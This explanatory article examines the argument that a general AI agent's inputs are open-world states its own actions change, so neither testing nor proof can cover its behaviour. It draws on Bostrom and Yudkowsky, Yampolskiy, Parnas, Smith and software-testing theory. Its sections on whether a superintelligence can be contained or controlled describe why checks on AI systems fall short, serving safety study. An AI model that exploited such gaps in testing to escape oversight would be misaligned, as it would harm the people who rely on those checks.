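# The argument that a general AI has the whole world as its input space

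## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

The argument that a general AI has the whole world as its input space is a claim in AI safety about the limits of testing and mathematical proof. Engineers usually check whether a program is safe by describing the inputs it can receive, then trying to show that it responds acceptably to all of them. Proponents of the argument say that nobody can write such a description for an AI agent that works on many kinds of task in the open world, partly because the agent changes that world as it works. They conclude that the ordinary ways of checking software cannot cover what such an agent will do. The claim also appears in philosophy and computability theory, and computer scientists were already making a similar one about missile defence in 1985.

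### The basic terms, on a very small program

A system's *input space* is the set of all inputs it can receive. For example, a simple thermostat controller turns a heater on or off based on the room temperature, in whole degrees from 0 to 40, and a signal that shows whether the heater is currently on. Its input space contains 41 × 2 = 82 possible inputs, few enough to list on a sheet of paper.

The controller also needs a *specification*, a statement of which behaviour counts as correct or safe. Here, the specification is that the controller turns the heater on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and leaves it alone in between. *Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and checking what it does. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, by proof or by exhaustive check. Because this controller has 82 possible inputs, an engineer can verify it by testing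 them all. *Validation* means showing that the specification captures what people need in the real world. A controller can pass all 82 tests and still leave a bedroom cold because someone mounted the sensor above a radiator. *Certification* is a formal judgement by an authority or an independent assessor that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessor may ask the makers for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

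Now suppose the controller must also wait five minutes before restarting a heater it has just switched off. Its answer to "17 degrees, heater off" then depends on what came before, so the 82-line table no longer determines it. An input is now a whole sequence of readings. For a system that acts on its surroundings, we need to consider the *history*, the alternating sequence of the system's actions and the inputs it receives: heater on, 18 degrees, heater on, 19 degrees, and so on.

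A system with memory cannot be checked completely from the outside. Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, writes in *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) that exhaustive black-box testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, works for memoryless functions on finite domains, such as simple logic circuits. For systems in general, a test case is a sequence of arbitrary length. An engineer who can read the thermostat's code can still check it completely, because its memory is one timer with a few settings and a proof can cover every combination of timer and input. Sifakis thought in 2023 that such a proof was not possible for neural networks, because nobody could extract a practical model of their behaviour to reason about.

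The thermostat is a *narrow system*, meaning that its makers built it for one restricted kind of task. A *general agent* chooses actions across many kinds of task, including some its makers did not foresee. Software assistants that browse the web, write and run programs, and send messages on a user's behalf are already partly general.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

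1. Assurance by testing or by proof needs a description of the system's input space, and a specification of what counts as safe behaviour across it.
2. The inputs of a general agent are states of the open world.
3. The agent's own actions change those states, and so change what it receives next.
4. Nobody can describe the resulting space in advance.
5. Therefore nobody can check, before the agent goes into use, that it will behave safely across all operating contexts.

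Premise 1 is almost a matter of definition. In Sifakis's notation, a system S in a test context C takes an input t and produces an output C[S](t), and a success criterion P sorts pairs of input and output into good and bad. To say that S satisfies P is to say that P(t, C[S](t)) is true for every t in the input domain, so the claim has no definite meaning until both the domain and P are specified. A proof about an agent that acts also needs a *world model*, a formal description of how the environment responds to actions, so that the prover can work out what the agent's actions lead to.

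Statistical testing drops the "every" in premise 1, but it still needs a description of the input space, along with how often each important kind of input occurs. An image classifier that labels one panda a gibbon isn't necessarily defective, and one error in 10,000 may be acceptable. But *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that an error rate is informative only if the test cases represent the system's future field of use, with each important kind of input appearing about as often as it will in practice. Otherwise the rate is vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which engineers tested a system and those in which people use it. Developers of self-driving cars deal with this by fixing an *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions under which they intend the car to work safely. Sifakis lists road types, speed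 range, weather, time of day and traffic regulations.

An agent that handles a company's purchasing illustrates the next two premises. It might receive an invoice, news of a port strike, a forged email from someone posing as a supplier, or a complaint about an order it placed last week. The first three come from a world that nobody arranged for the agent's benefit (premise 2). The complaint exists only because of what the agent did (premise 3). To list every possible input to this job, an engineer would have to list everything that can affect purchasing, including the consequences of every purchase.

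The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which holds that people cannot describe the situations behind an AI's inputs in enough detail to say what safe behaviour in them would be. The premise has to be about situations because the inputs themselves can be easy to describe. A language-model agent receives strings of text from a fixed alphabet up to some maximum length, and one line of mathematics describes that set completely. But that description doesn't help with premise 1, because the specification has to separate safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour, and the text alone often isn't enough to tell which is which. A request to delete old backups, for example, is harmless if other copies exist and disastrous if they don't. Premise 4 seems plausible, though it is a judgement about what people can foresee, and nobody has derived it from anything more basic.

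Step 5 concerns only what anyone can check beforehand, so it is compatible with an agent that is in fact safe everywhere. The five steps support the weak conclusion that assurance about a general agent has to come from methods other than checking behaviour context by context. They do not establish the strong conclusion that no assurance is possible at all. That would require a further premise, that every kind of assurance worth having works by covering the input space.

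### Envisioned events and predictable aims

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a detailed version of the argument about general AI. Bostrom is a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They illustrate general intelligence by comparing humans with other animals. A bee can build hives and a beaver can build dams, but a human can learn to do both by watching. The AI systems they had in mind were specialized like the bee. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not play checkers. They think the safety problems of such a system are fairly easy to imagine. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would operate "across many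 novel contexts that cannot be predicted in advance", which they call a qualitatively different class of problem.

The design of an ordinary machine ensures safety only for the events its designers envisioned. The designers of a nuclear reactor picture specific events that could happen inside it, such as valves failing, computers failing and cores heating up, and they build the reactor so that none of these ends in catastrophe. The designer of a toaster pictures bread and how it reacts to a heating element. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, so if somebody puts cloth in the slot, the same mechanism runs in a situation nobody pictured, and the cloth may catch fire.

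Deep Blue already fell outside this pattern. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. Storing their own preferred moves would also have made the machine play no better than they did, and they were not world champions. To build a better player than themselves, they had to give up predicting its individual moves. They could still be justifiably confident that its moves would lead towards positions that count as won under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call such a criterion *non-local* because it refers to distant consequences. A *local* description would say what the machine does in reply to a particular attack on its king.

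Deep Blue is good evidence that people can reasonably trust a system whose behaviour they can't predict, but weak evidence that they can still do so when premise 4 holds. The rules of chess fix every legal position, every legal reply and the exact meaning of winning. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had a perfect input space, world model and specification, and lacked only the computing power to go through every case. The developers of a general agent lack those three things as well as the computing power.

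Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare a general AI to humans. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, few of which their ancestors faced, and some people have walked on the Moon although no ancestor had to cope with anything like a vacuum. No compact list covers the behaviours by which humans get food. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that there may likewise be no simple way to specify good behaviour for a general AI by describing the behaviours themselves. Its makers would have to specify something like "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". A system can have that design property only if it works out the consequences of its own actions, which a toaster cannot do.

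Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge that this sounds weak as a guarantee. They compare it to an engineer promising that an airplane is very safe while having no idea how it will fly, whether by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium. Still, they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems, and they ask for a way to tell a trustworthy assurance of this kind from mere hope. They conclude that verifying safety becomes harder because "we must verify what the system is trying to do", whereas engineers used to verify safe behaviour in all operating contexts. This is step 5 followed by the weak conclusion. Whether a system's aims can be verified is a further question.

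### The state of the world as input

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) states premise 2 most bluntly: superintelligent machines "have the state of the world as their input". The paper is about computability, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer can solve. It models a superintelligent machine as running a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acting on the world according to the result R(D). Using this setup, it proves that no general procedure for detecting harmful programs can exist.

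The argument depends on the claim that any part of the world might come to affect what a general AI receives as input, so its makers can't safely ignore any part. The AI can't literally take in the whole world, because no set of sensors delivers the world's state, least of all to a machine that is itself part of that world. The claim doesn't depend on superintelligence, since it is true to a considerable degree of an ordinary agent with a web browser.

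Alfonseca and colleagues give a reason for accepting such an open input. They point out that formal verification works well for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that engineers use it in safety-critical areas such as train scheduling. But they say the same restriction would defeat the purpose of a superintelligent machine, because society's hardest problems, including epidemics, poverty and climate change, don't come with restricted inputs. A system with restricted inputs can still help with some of these problems. For example, a model that forecasts infections from case counts helps with epidemics, and its inputs are easy to describe. Premise 2 is true of an agent because somebody chose to build and connect it that way, and a different choice would make it false. But the people who want general agents mostly want them for work that nobody has managed to divide into narrow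 tasks, and for those agents Alfonseca and colleagues seem to be right.

Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They note that computer scientists accept approximate solutions to other unsolvable problems, and that at best the error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has taken the argument further than most, though in several papers he combines it with other arguments that need to be separated from it. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy 2016) describes an "AI-Verifier", a tool that could verify the behaviour of intelligent systems "in novel environments unknown at the time of design". Yampolskiy writes that AI differs from other software in that it learns new behaviours and acts semi-autonomously in novel situations. To support premise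 4, he quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who work on formal verification of AI. They warn that it may be impossible even to say which variables of the environment a model should include, let alone to model everything the environment might do.

He also quotes Gerwin Klein, another specialist in formal verification, who says that if someone builds a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". This is not true in general. A programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move without knowing which legal move it will make, because legality depends only on the position and the move. Unexpected behaviour can be safe wherever someone can state the safety condition without knowing the behaviour in advance. Klein's remark applies to a general agent only if no such condition exists for the harms that matter. Bostrom and Yudkowsky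 suspect that this is the case when they say that there may be no local specification of good behaviour.

The same paper also argues, separately from the open world, that every verification is merely probable, because someone has to check the tool that checks the proof, then check that checker, and so on without end. This regress applies to the 82-line thermostat as much as to a superintelligence, so it can't explain why general agents should be special.

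A third strand of the argument is about the stakes. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) accept that developers of intelligent agents can reuse many methods for testing software piece by piece, but doubt that methods for testing a finished product will still work. (The co-author's name, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, looks like a joke.) Beta testing, where a company releases nearly finished software so that users can report faults, is a poor idea if the software is superintelligent and a single failure could be an irreversible catastrophe. This is an argument against running the test, whereas premises 1 to 4 are about how little the test would cover. The two arguments support each other, but someone could accept only one of them.

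In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) describes a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe, which programmers can verify from its source code, as fully controllable, explainable and safe. For a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, he thinks the best available result is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. He adds that anything short of 100% is not enough where the existence of humanity is at stake. This brings the weak conclusion close to the strong one, but it relies on a view about acceptable risk that is not in the five steps. Someone who accepts a small probability of disaster from other technologies, or who thinks the alternatives carry their own risks, can agree with all of Yampolskiy's technical points and still reject that view.

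Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky at length against declaring the problem insoluble. Yudkowsky observes that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample refutes it. So at least one of the two authors who gave the argument its general-AI form has explicitly resisted its strong conclusion.

### Missile defence and the rising moon

These concerns predate research on AGI. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs of correctness would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics, partly because real programs are so complex to specify. In 1985, the United States was planning a computer-controlled defense against nuclear missiles, and the question of what anyone can know about a program before it is used became urgent.

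President Reagan had called for the shield, known as the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983. Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, sat on the panel that advised on its computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and published his reasons as eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He wrote that nobody could know the flight characteristics of the targets before the battle, and that the enemy could change some of them on the day of the attack. He added that nobody could predict which of the system's own computers and communication links would still be working, and that the whole system could not be tested under realistic conditions before its first real use.

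Parnas drew a comparison with software that people do come to trust. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's program leads to extensive ground tests and then to flight tests in conditions close to battle. Faults still show up in battle, and the military repairs them on the spot. Programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam debugging notes covered the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war would end before anyone could make such repairs.

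Engineers can rely on a new building before it has been through a once-in-a-century storm, and Parnas explains why they can't rely on untested software in the same way. Continuous mathematics describes how a building or a bridge behaves, and under a continuous function a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output. Engineers can therefore use the mathematics and a few tests to predict what happens in all the conditions between those tested. Software has a very large number of separate states and no such continuity, so a correct answer in one case guarantees nothing about the neighbouring case. Before digital computers, engineers made up for the lack of continuity in discrete machines, such as the thermostat, by testing every state, which they could do because there were few.

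Parnas argued that mathematical proof could not show that the missile shield's software would work either. He had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines that did neatly defined mathematical tasks. Even if size were no obstacle, there was no specification to prove the software against, and if somebody wrote one, nobody could show that a program satisfying it would do what people expected. This applies premise 1 to a particular system and uses premise 4 to explain why the system fails it. Other computer scientists objected at the time that no law of their subject forbids reliable software that nobody can test in wartime. They were right, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law. He argued that nobody would have good grounds for confidence in the software, which is a claim about assurance, like step 5. A later column in *Communications of the ACM* judged his 1985 arguments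 still valid for missile defence.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had prepared a paper on the same subject for a symposium at a congress of physicians against nuclear war, which opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith 1985) opens with an incident of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected from it, which the designers had not thought of. According to Smith, the officers who assessed the threat used common sense, as tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* reports that the staff calmly checked the system in some versions of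 the story, while others describe a "sense of panic". *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, which takes its title from Smith's closing line, says the commander needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish the error.

Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. To design any program, people first form a model of the part of the world it deals with, and every model has to leave things out to be usable. They write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that the program and specification agree, but it doesn't show that the model fits the world of real missiles and radars in which the program acts. If someone had written a specification for the 1960 system and proved the software against it, the specification would most likely have left out the moon too. Smith suggested that computer scientists replace the word "correctness"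 with "relative consistency".

He shows how easily the gap opens, even when a program deals only with numbers. Suppose the specification requires a program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B whose product is C. A programmer writes the code, proves that it meets the specification, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither number may be 1, and the new version returns −1 and −14. Each version passes verification but fails validation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on software safety, has since made the same point about accidents. In a passage that the blogger egdaylight sets beside Smith's paper, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

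Two points in Smith's paper count against the strong conclusion. The first is that people also act in an unlimited world using partial models, and nobody expects a proof of correctness from a person. Instead, we learn over time whether someone is reliable, experienced and capable of good judgement. The second is that people come to accept most software in much the same way, after it has worked tolerably well in its intended setting for a substantial period in which failures could be tolerated. Missile defence alarmed Smith because it would never get such a period.

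The Thule radar also weakens the contrast that Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw. It was about as narrow as a system can be, with one job and one kind of signal, yet it still encountered something its designers had not envisioned. Nuclear reactors, their model of engineering with envisioned events, don't fit the contrast neatly either. Smith's paper mentions Three Mile Island, the American plant whose design relied on human operators to step in, and where the operators failed to do what the designers had counted on. If premise 4 is true of a radar station and a power plant, then what makes it true is a system's connection to the world, not its generality.

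Generality probably matters most after a surprise. Once people know that the moon reflects the signal of a missile-warning radar, they can add it to the radar's model, and the next surprise will at least involve something else that reflects radar. Each correction leaves fewer oversights in the same small set. When a general agent goes wrong while booking freight, its makers may learn almost nothing from the correction about how it will behave when asked to run a laboratory.

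## Is the difficulty the size of the input space?

Almost every useful program has more possible inputs than anyone could try, yet engineers still test programs. A critic can therefore object that if testing a general agent fails only because its input space is too big, the same argument applies to a pocket calculator, and the difficulty doesn't come from generality.

### Two input spaces that nobody can exhaust

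The objection is right about the numbers. One circuit in a processor adds two whole numbers, each 64 binary digits (bits) long. Each number can take 2⁶⁴ values, so the adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Testing even a billionth of them would take about 10¹³ years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

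A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, the length of a page or two. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would be left.

An adder and a language model both have finite input spaces, and nobody will ever test every input to either. The language model's is vastly larger, but that makes no practical difference, because a tester can't get through even a billionth of the adder's. Yet chip makers check adders well enough for banks to rely on them, so the size of the input space can't be what makes a system untestable.

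### Why eight sums can be enough

In its simplest form, an adder is a chain of 64 small cells that work like the columns in addition by hand. Each cell takes one bit from each number and a carry from the previous column, and it produces one bit of the sum and a carry for the next column. Three bits have only eight combinations. Because every sum uses all the cells, eight well-chosen sums can give every cell every combination it can receive. Zero plus zero, for example, gives all 64 cells the combination "0, 0, no carry". If an engineer knows that the chip has this design, that its cells have no memory, and that at most one cell is faulty, then correct answers to those eight sums, including the final carry, show that the adder is right for all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers.

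This works because the inputs fall into classes whose members the circuit treats alike, and because anyone can check an output by doing the sum. They don't need to know where the numbers came from or what will happen to the answer.

A tester who doesn't know the design is much worse off. Someone could build an adder that gives the right answer for every pair except one, and any feasible amount of testing from outside would be unlikely to find that pair. The eight sums are convincing because of what the engineer already knew about the circuit.

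### What one passing test is evidence for

In the 1970s, computer scientists began to work out what a tester has to assume. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. Their theorem relies on a *test criterion*, a rule for which sets of tests count as thorough. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe the two properties the criterion needs. It is *reliable* if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion would reveal that error.

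The core of the proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose a program passes one test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion but still contains an error. Validity means that another test set satisfying the criterion would catch the error. Reliability means that both sets must produce the same result, so the program should have failed the first set too. This contradicts the assumption that it passed, so the program contains no error.

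It is hard to know whether a criterion has these properties. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement in a program, or every path through it, is usually not enough. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of tests reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program is incorrect, and proved that no computable strategy produces such a set for every program. The original definitions also had an odd consequence, which Zhu and colleagues credit to Weyuker and Ostrand, that any criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. A criterion too weak ever to catch a program's errors counts as reliable because the program passes every set of tests that meets the criterion.

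Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, turned to classes of inputs instead. A class is *revealing*, or homogeneous, if the program handles either all of its members correctly or none of them. Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, writes the same idea as an explicit assumption about the program, which she calls a *uniformity hypothesis*. For a program P, a class of inputs D and a required property Φ, it reads:

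*For any t₀ in D, if P satisfies Φ(t₀), then P satisfies Φ(t) for every t in D.*

Under this assumption, one passing case stands for its whole class. Gaudel thinks nobody should present a set of tests without the assumptions behind it, because weaker assumptions require more tests. A tester who assumes almost nothing has to run the exhaustive set, which is generally infinite, while one who assumes the program is correct doesn't need any tests. Every practical set of tests is a compromise between these extremes.

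The assumption is unreliable even for small programs. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) uses the example of a program that reads the lengths of three sides and names the type of triangle. A tester tries sides of 5, 5 and 5, and the program correctly prints "equilateral". It may still print "equilateral" for some triangle that is only isosceles, and the tester could choose inputs for years without finding that triangle. Hamlet and Taylor prove that one test per class would establish correctness if all members of a class had the same correct output and the same actual output. But nobody can know that every class meets this condition without having already proved the program correct. If some classes don't meet it, dividing up the inputs may help no more than picking them at random.

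They conclude that passing such tests gives little confidence in a program. They still recommend the method for finding faults, and consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use. Testers of ordinary software can therefore complain, just as testers of a general agent do, that they can't be sure of their classes. The argument identifies a special problem for the general agent only if the agent is worse off in some further way.

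### Four things a general agent lacks

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) shows how testers of ordinary software can derive tests from a specification. Its example is a `find` command, which prints every line of a file that contains a given pattern. The tester reads the specification and lists seven things that can affect the command, such as the pattern's length, whether it is in quotation marks, and how often it occurs in the file. The tester then divides each into a few choices. For length, the pattern may be empty, one character long, many characters long, or longer than any line in the file. A tool combines the choices, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,944 kinds of test before the tester rules out combinations that are impossible or not worth trying.

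The tester may have divided the inputs badly. Treating all patterns of "many characters" as one class is a uniformity hypothesis that could be false. But colleagues can inspect and correct the list, and it reduces an unlimited supply of files and patterns to something a small team can finish.

To do the same for the purchasing agent, a tester would first have to list every relevant variable. The list would include price, stock and delivery date, but also the supplier's finances, trade sanctions and whether the manager who sent the request still works for the company. The tester could always think of another variable, and has no specification that defines when the list is complete.

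Without such a list, there is also no rule that generates the cases. A tester can collect old purchasing records or ask a language model to invent thousands of scenarios. Either may produce useful tests, but the tester can't tell from either which kinds of situation are still missing. With the seven entries, anyone can check that the 1,944 combinations are all there are.

The agent's tester also needs *a check on outputs that ignores later consequences*. The output of `find` is right or wrong as soon as it appears, but an order for 500 pumps may look sensible today and turn out to be a mistake when the factory that needed them closes. Testers call the difficulty of recognising a correct result the *oracle problem*, and Gaudel notes that it affects ordinary software too, for example in numerical analysis, where nobody may know the right answer in advance. It is easy to check some things about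 the agent's orders, such as whether they exceed the budget. It is harder to check whether an order was wise, which is often what the company most wants to know.

Finally, there is no *assurance that similar-looking situations call for similar acts*. Suppose the agent receives an invoice for €40,000 from a supplier the company has paid every month for six years. The goods have arrived and the price matches the order, so the agent should pay. But if the account number differs from the one on last month's invoice, the agent should hold the payment, because a changed account number is a common sign of fraud. If the finance department rang the supplier last week and confirmed the new account, the agent should pay after all. If a court also declared the supplier insolvent this morning, the agent should hold the payment again until someone establishes who is entitled to the money.

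A tester who treated "invoices from known suppliers that match the order" as one class, and tried only the plain case, would learn very little about the other three. The court's decision doesn't appear on the invoice. Parnas argued that a program's actual output can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. In this example the *right* output also changes abruptly, so even a system whose output changed smoothly would go wrong.

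Sensitivity to small changes isn't enough to cause the problem. Changing one bit of the adder's input changes the correct sum, but by a predictable power of two. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a new fact changes what a purchasing agent should do. The company can write rules for the reversals it knows about, such as never paying into a new account without a phone call, and each rule makes the agent safer and easier to test. But the tester's class is still unreliable if facts that nobody has thought of could also reverse the right action.

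### Compilers and operating systems

Compilers and operating systems look like counterexamples. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run, and it has to handle any text it is given. An operating system has to keep working whatever programs its users install. Engineers test both, and much of the world depends on them.

A compiler's tester has most of what the agent's tester lacks. The definition of the programming language lists every construct the compiler must handle and specifies what most programs should do when they run. Its grammar can be used to generate as many test programs as anyone wants. Checking the compiler's output is harder. Gaudel gives compilers as an example where the oracle problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the compiler's translation does the same as the original. Testers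 get round this by choosing programs whose results they already know, running the translated versions and comparing the results. So a system can partly lack one of the four features and still be usefully testable.

Operating systems are the better counterexample, because people use them for all kinds of tasks. But the specification of an operating system doesn't cover what its users are trying to achieve. If a student deletes the only copy of a thesis, the operating system has worked correctly as long as the file is gone. An assistant that deleted the same file while tidying the student's folders would have made a serious mistake, because the student expects the assistant to supply the judgement that an operating system leaves to its user.

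These systems therefore have open inputs, but their narrow duties make them testable. This corrects the argument as people often state it, because a system that "can receive anything" isn't necessarily hard to test. For the argument to hold, the system's specification must also cover what its outputs lead to in situations that nobody has described. Designers can apply this by giving parts of an agent narrow duties. For example, a filter that blocks every payment above €10,000 until a person approves it doesn't have to assess whether the payment is wise, so engineers can test it much as they test any other program.

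### Does a capable system need fewer tests?

A more optimistic reply is that capable systems *generalise*, meaning they handle cases unlike those they learned from. If a system understands invoices, each test it passes should be evidence about many other cases, and better systems should need fewer tests. People already judge each other this way. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers only a few roads, but we accept a pass as evidence that someone can drive on other roads too.

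The examiner relies on a lot of background knowledge about people. Someone who copes with twenty junctions will almost certainly cope with the next, and someone who can read the road signs will not mistake a lorry for a cloud. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this sort of knowledge doesn't carry over to AI. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them in a single score. Human abilities come in combinations that other humans find familiar. An AI system has a different architecture and history, so it is likely to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

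Chilson and Schwitzgebel's clearest example is intelligence tests. Language models can score above the human average, but a high score is evidence of other abilities, at best, in humans, the only species in which researchers have found that the two are correlated. They conclude that success on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability beyond it. They apply the same standard to critics of AI, arguing that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. For safety testing, this second conclusion means that a very capable system can still fail on a case that looks easy, so its general ability is no reason to skip the easy cases.

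Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that classifiers respond consistently to features that people can't see. If so, the tester's uniformity hypothesis fails because the tester has grouped images by how they look to humans, while the classifier's behaviour depends partly on these other features.

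Rewording a question is a simple way to look for the same problem in language models, since a paraphrase is a clear case of an input that belongs in the same class as the original. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports such a test on four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but between 8 and 23% of the individual answers changed, so gains on some questions roughly cancelled losses on others. One of the systems, SlideChat, also did no worse when the researchers removed the slide or substituted the wrong one, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it could read slides.

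Models may have memorised the answers to the original questions during training, but *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Models often got the original right and a paraphrase wrong. In many other cases they did the reverse, which memorising the original can't explain. Large models are also sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Scoring each answer option by its most favourable paraphrase typically narrowed the gap between a model's English and Spanish results, so part of the original gap came from wording.

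General systems have this weakness too, not only specialised ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares 15 models on two sets of tasks and finds that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Much more accurate models still gave inconsistent results from one run to the next and were still brittle when the researchers rephrased the instructions. This is the most direct evidence against the optimistic reply, which depends on reliability rising with capability. However, two years is a short record, and later models could break the pattern.

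*PersistBench* (2026), by contrast, found that paraphrasing barely changed most models' failure rates in a check on 50 samples. The benchmark measures how assistants with a long-term memory of their users go wrong, for example by bringing up a remembered fact where it doesn't belong. For misplaced memories, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 36% to 34% and Llama 4 Maverick from 70% to 64%, while Gemini 3 Pro moved more, from 68% to 76%. Wording clearly doesn't dominate everything these models do. But a failure rate can stay steady while many individual answers change, as the slide-reading systems show. A steady rate therefore helps with estimating how often a system fails, which is a matter of statistical sampling, but not with inferring from one passing case that the next one is safe.

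The rewordings in such tests may also be too mild. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers mostly choose paraphrases that keep the meaning and vary the language, rather than those most likely to expose a model's weaknesses. Testers can't simply pick those, because nobody knows in advance which they are. Hamlet and Taylor described the same problem in 1990, writing that the classes that would expose unknown faults are as unknown as the faults.

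*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) puts the reply about generalisation into mathematical terms. It defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, which specifies the possible tasks and how likely each one is. It also claims that arbitrarily small changes in that distribution can destroy generality, because of "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which performance drops sharply. This seems too strong as a general warning. If 1% of the probability moves from some tasks to others, the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point, so a system that fails on 2% of tasks where 5% is tolerable would stay within the limit. The warning has more force where the tolerable rate is close to zero, as it is for catastrophic harm.

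Under Majumdar's definition, a claim that a system generalises well, like an error rate, means little without a description of where the system will be used. The tester could not write that description for the purchasing agent, which makes this consequence of the definition more damaging to the optimistic reply.

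## What changes when the agent's own actions shape what it meets next?

Even if the purchasing agent's tester had a description of the situations the agent will meet, that description would fit only that version of the agent. A version that haggles harder would get different replies from suppliers and so face different situations. This is premise 3 of the argument, and it applies to narrow systems as well as general ones.

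### How a policy selects its own test cases

A program that labels a fixed collection of X-ray images has no effect on which image comes next, so a hospital can run two programs on the same 10,000 images and compare their error rates fairly.

An agent, by contrast, follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing its next action given the history so far. The environment then supplies the next input. If π is the policy and E describes how the environment responds, the probability of a history with actions a₁ to a_T and inputs x₁ to x_T is a product over all the steps t:

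*P(history) = ∏ π(aₜ | history so far) × E(xₜ | history so far, aₜ)*

Replacing π with another policy changes which histories are likely, even if E stays the same. So the tester can't fix the mix of test cases before choosing the agent.

Feedback doesn't enlarge the set of possible inputs. Every version of the purchasing agent could receive the same strings of text, so a check that covered every possible history would work equally well for all of them. Premise 3 matters when a tester can check only a sample, because the sample has to resemble what the agent will meet.

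### What a recording leaves out

Developers of self-driving cars know this problem well. They can test a driving system cheaply by feeding it camera images from a trip that a person drove, then comparing the system's planned path with the path the person took. They call this *open-loop* testing because the system's output never affects its input.

Suppose the person stopped for a cyclist, but the system would have kept rolling at 10 km/h. A second later, the system's car would be nearly three metres further on and much closer to the cyclist. But the next image in the recording still shows the view from the stopped car. The test counts one disagreement, and nobody learns whether the system would have braked late or hit the cyclist.

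In *closed-loop* testing, each new input depends on what the system has just done, and a simulator usually generates it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes this from replay, which scores the system on the expert's situations rather than on those its own driving leads to. Replay can also be too harsh, because it may penalise a system for overtaking a parked van when the human driver waited behind it, even though either choice was fine.

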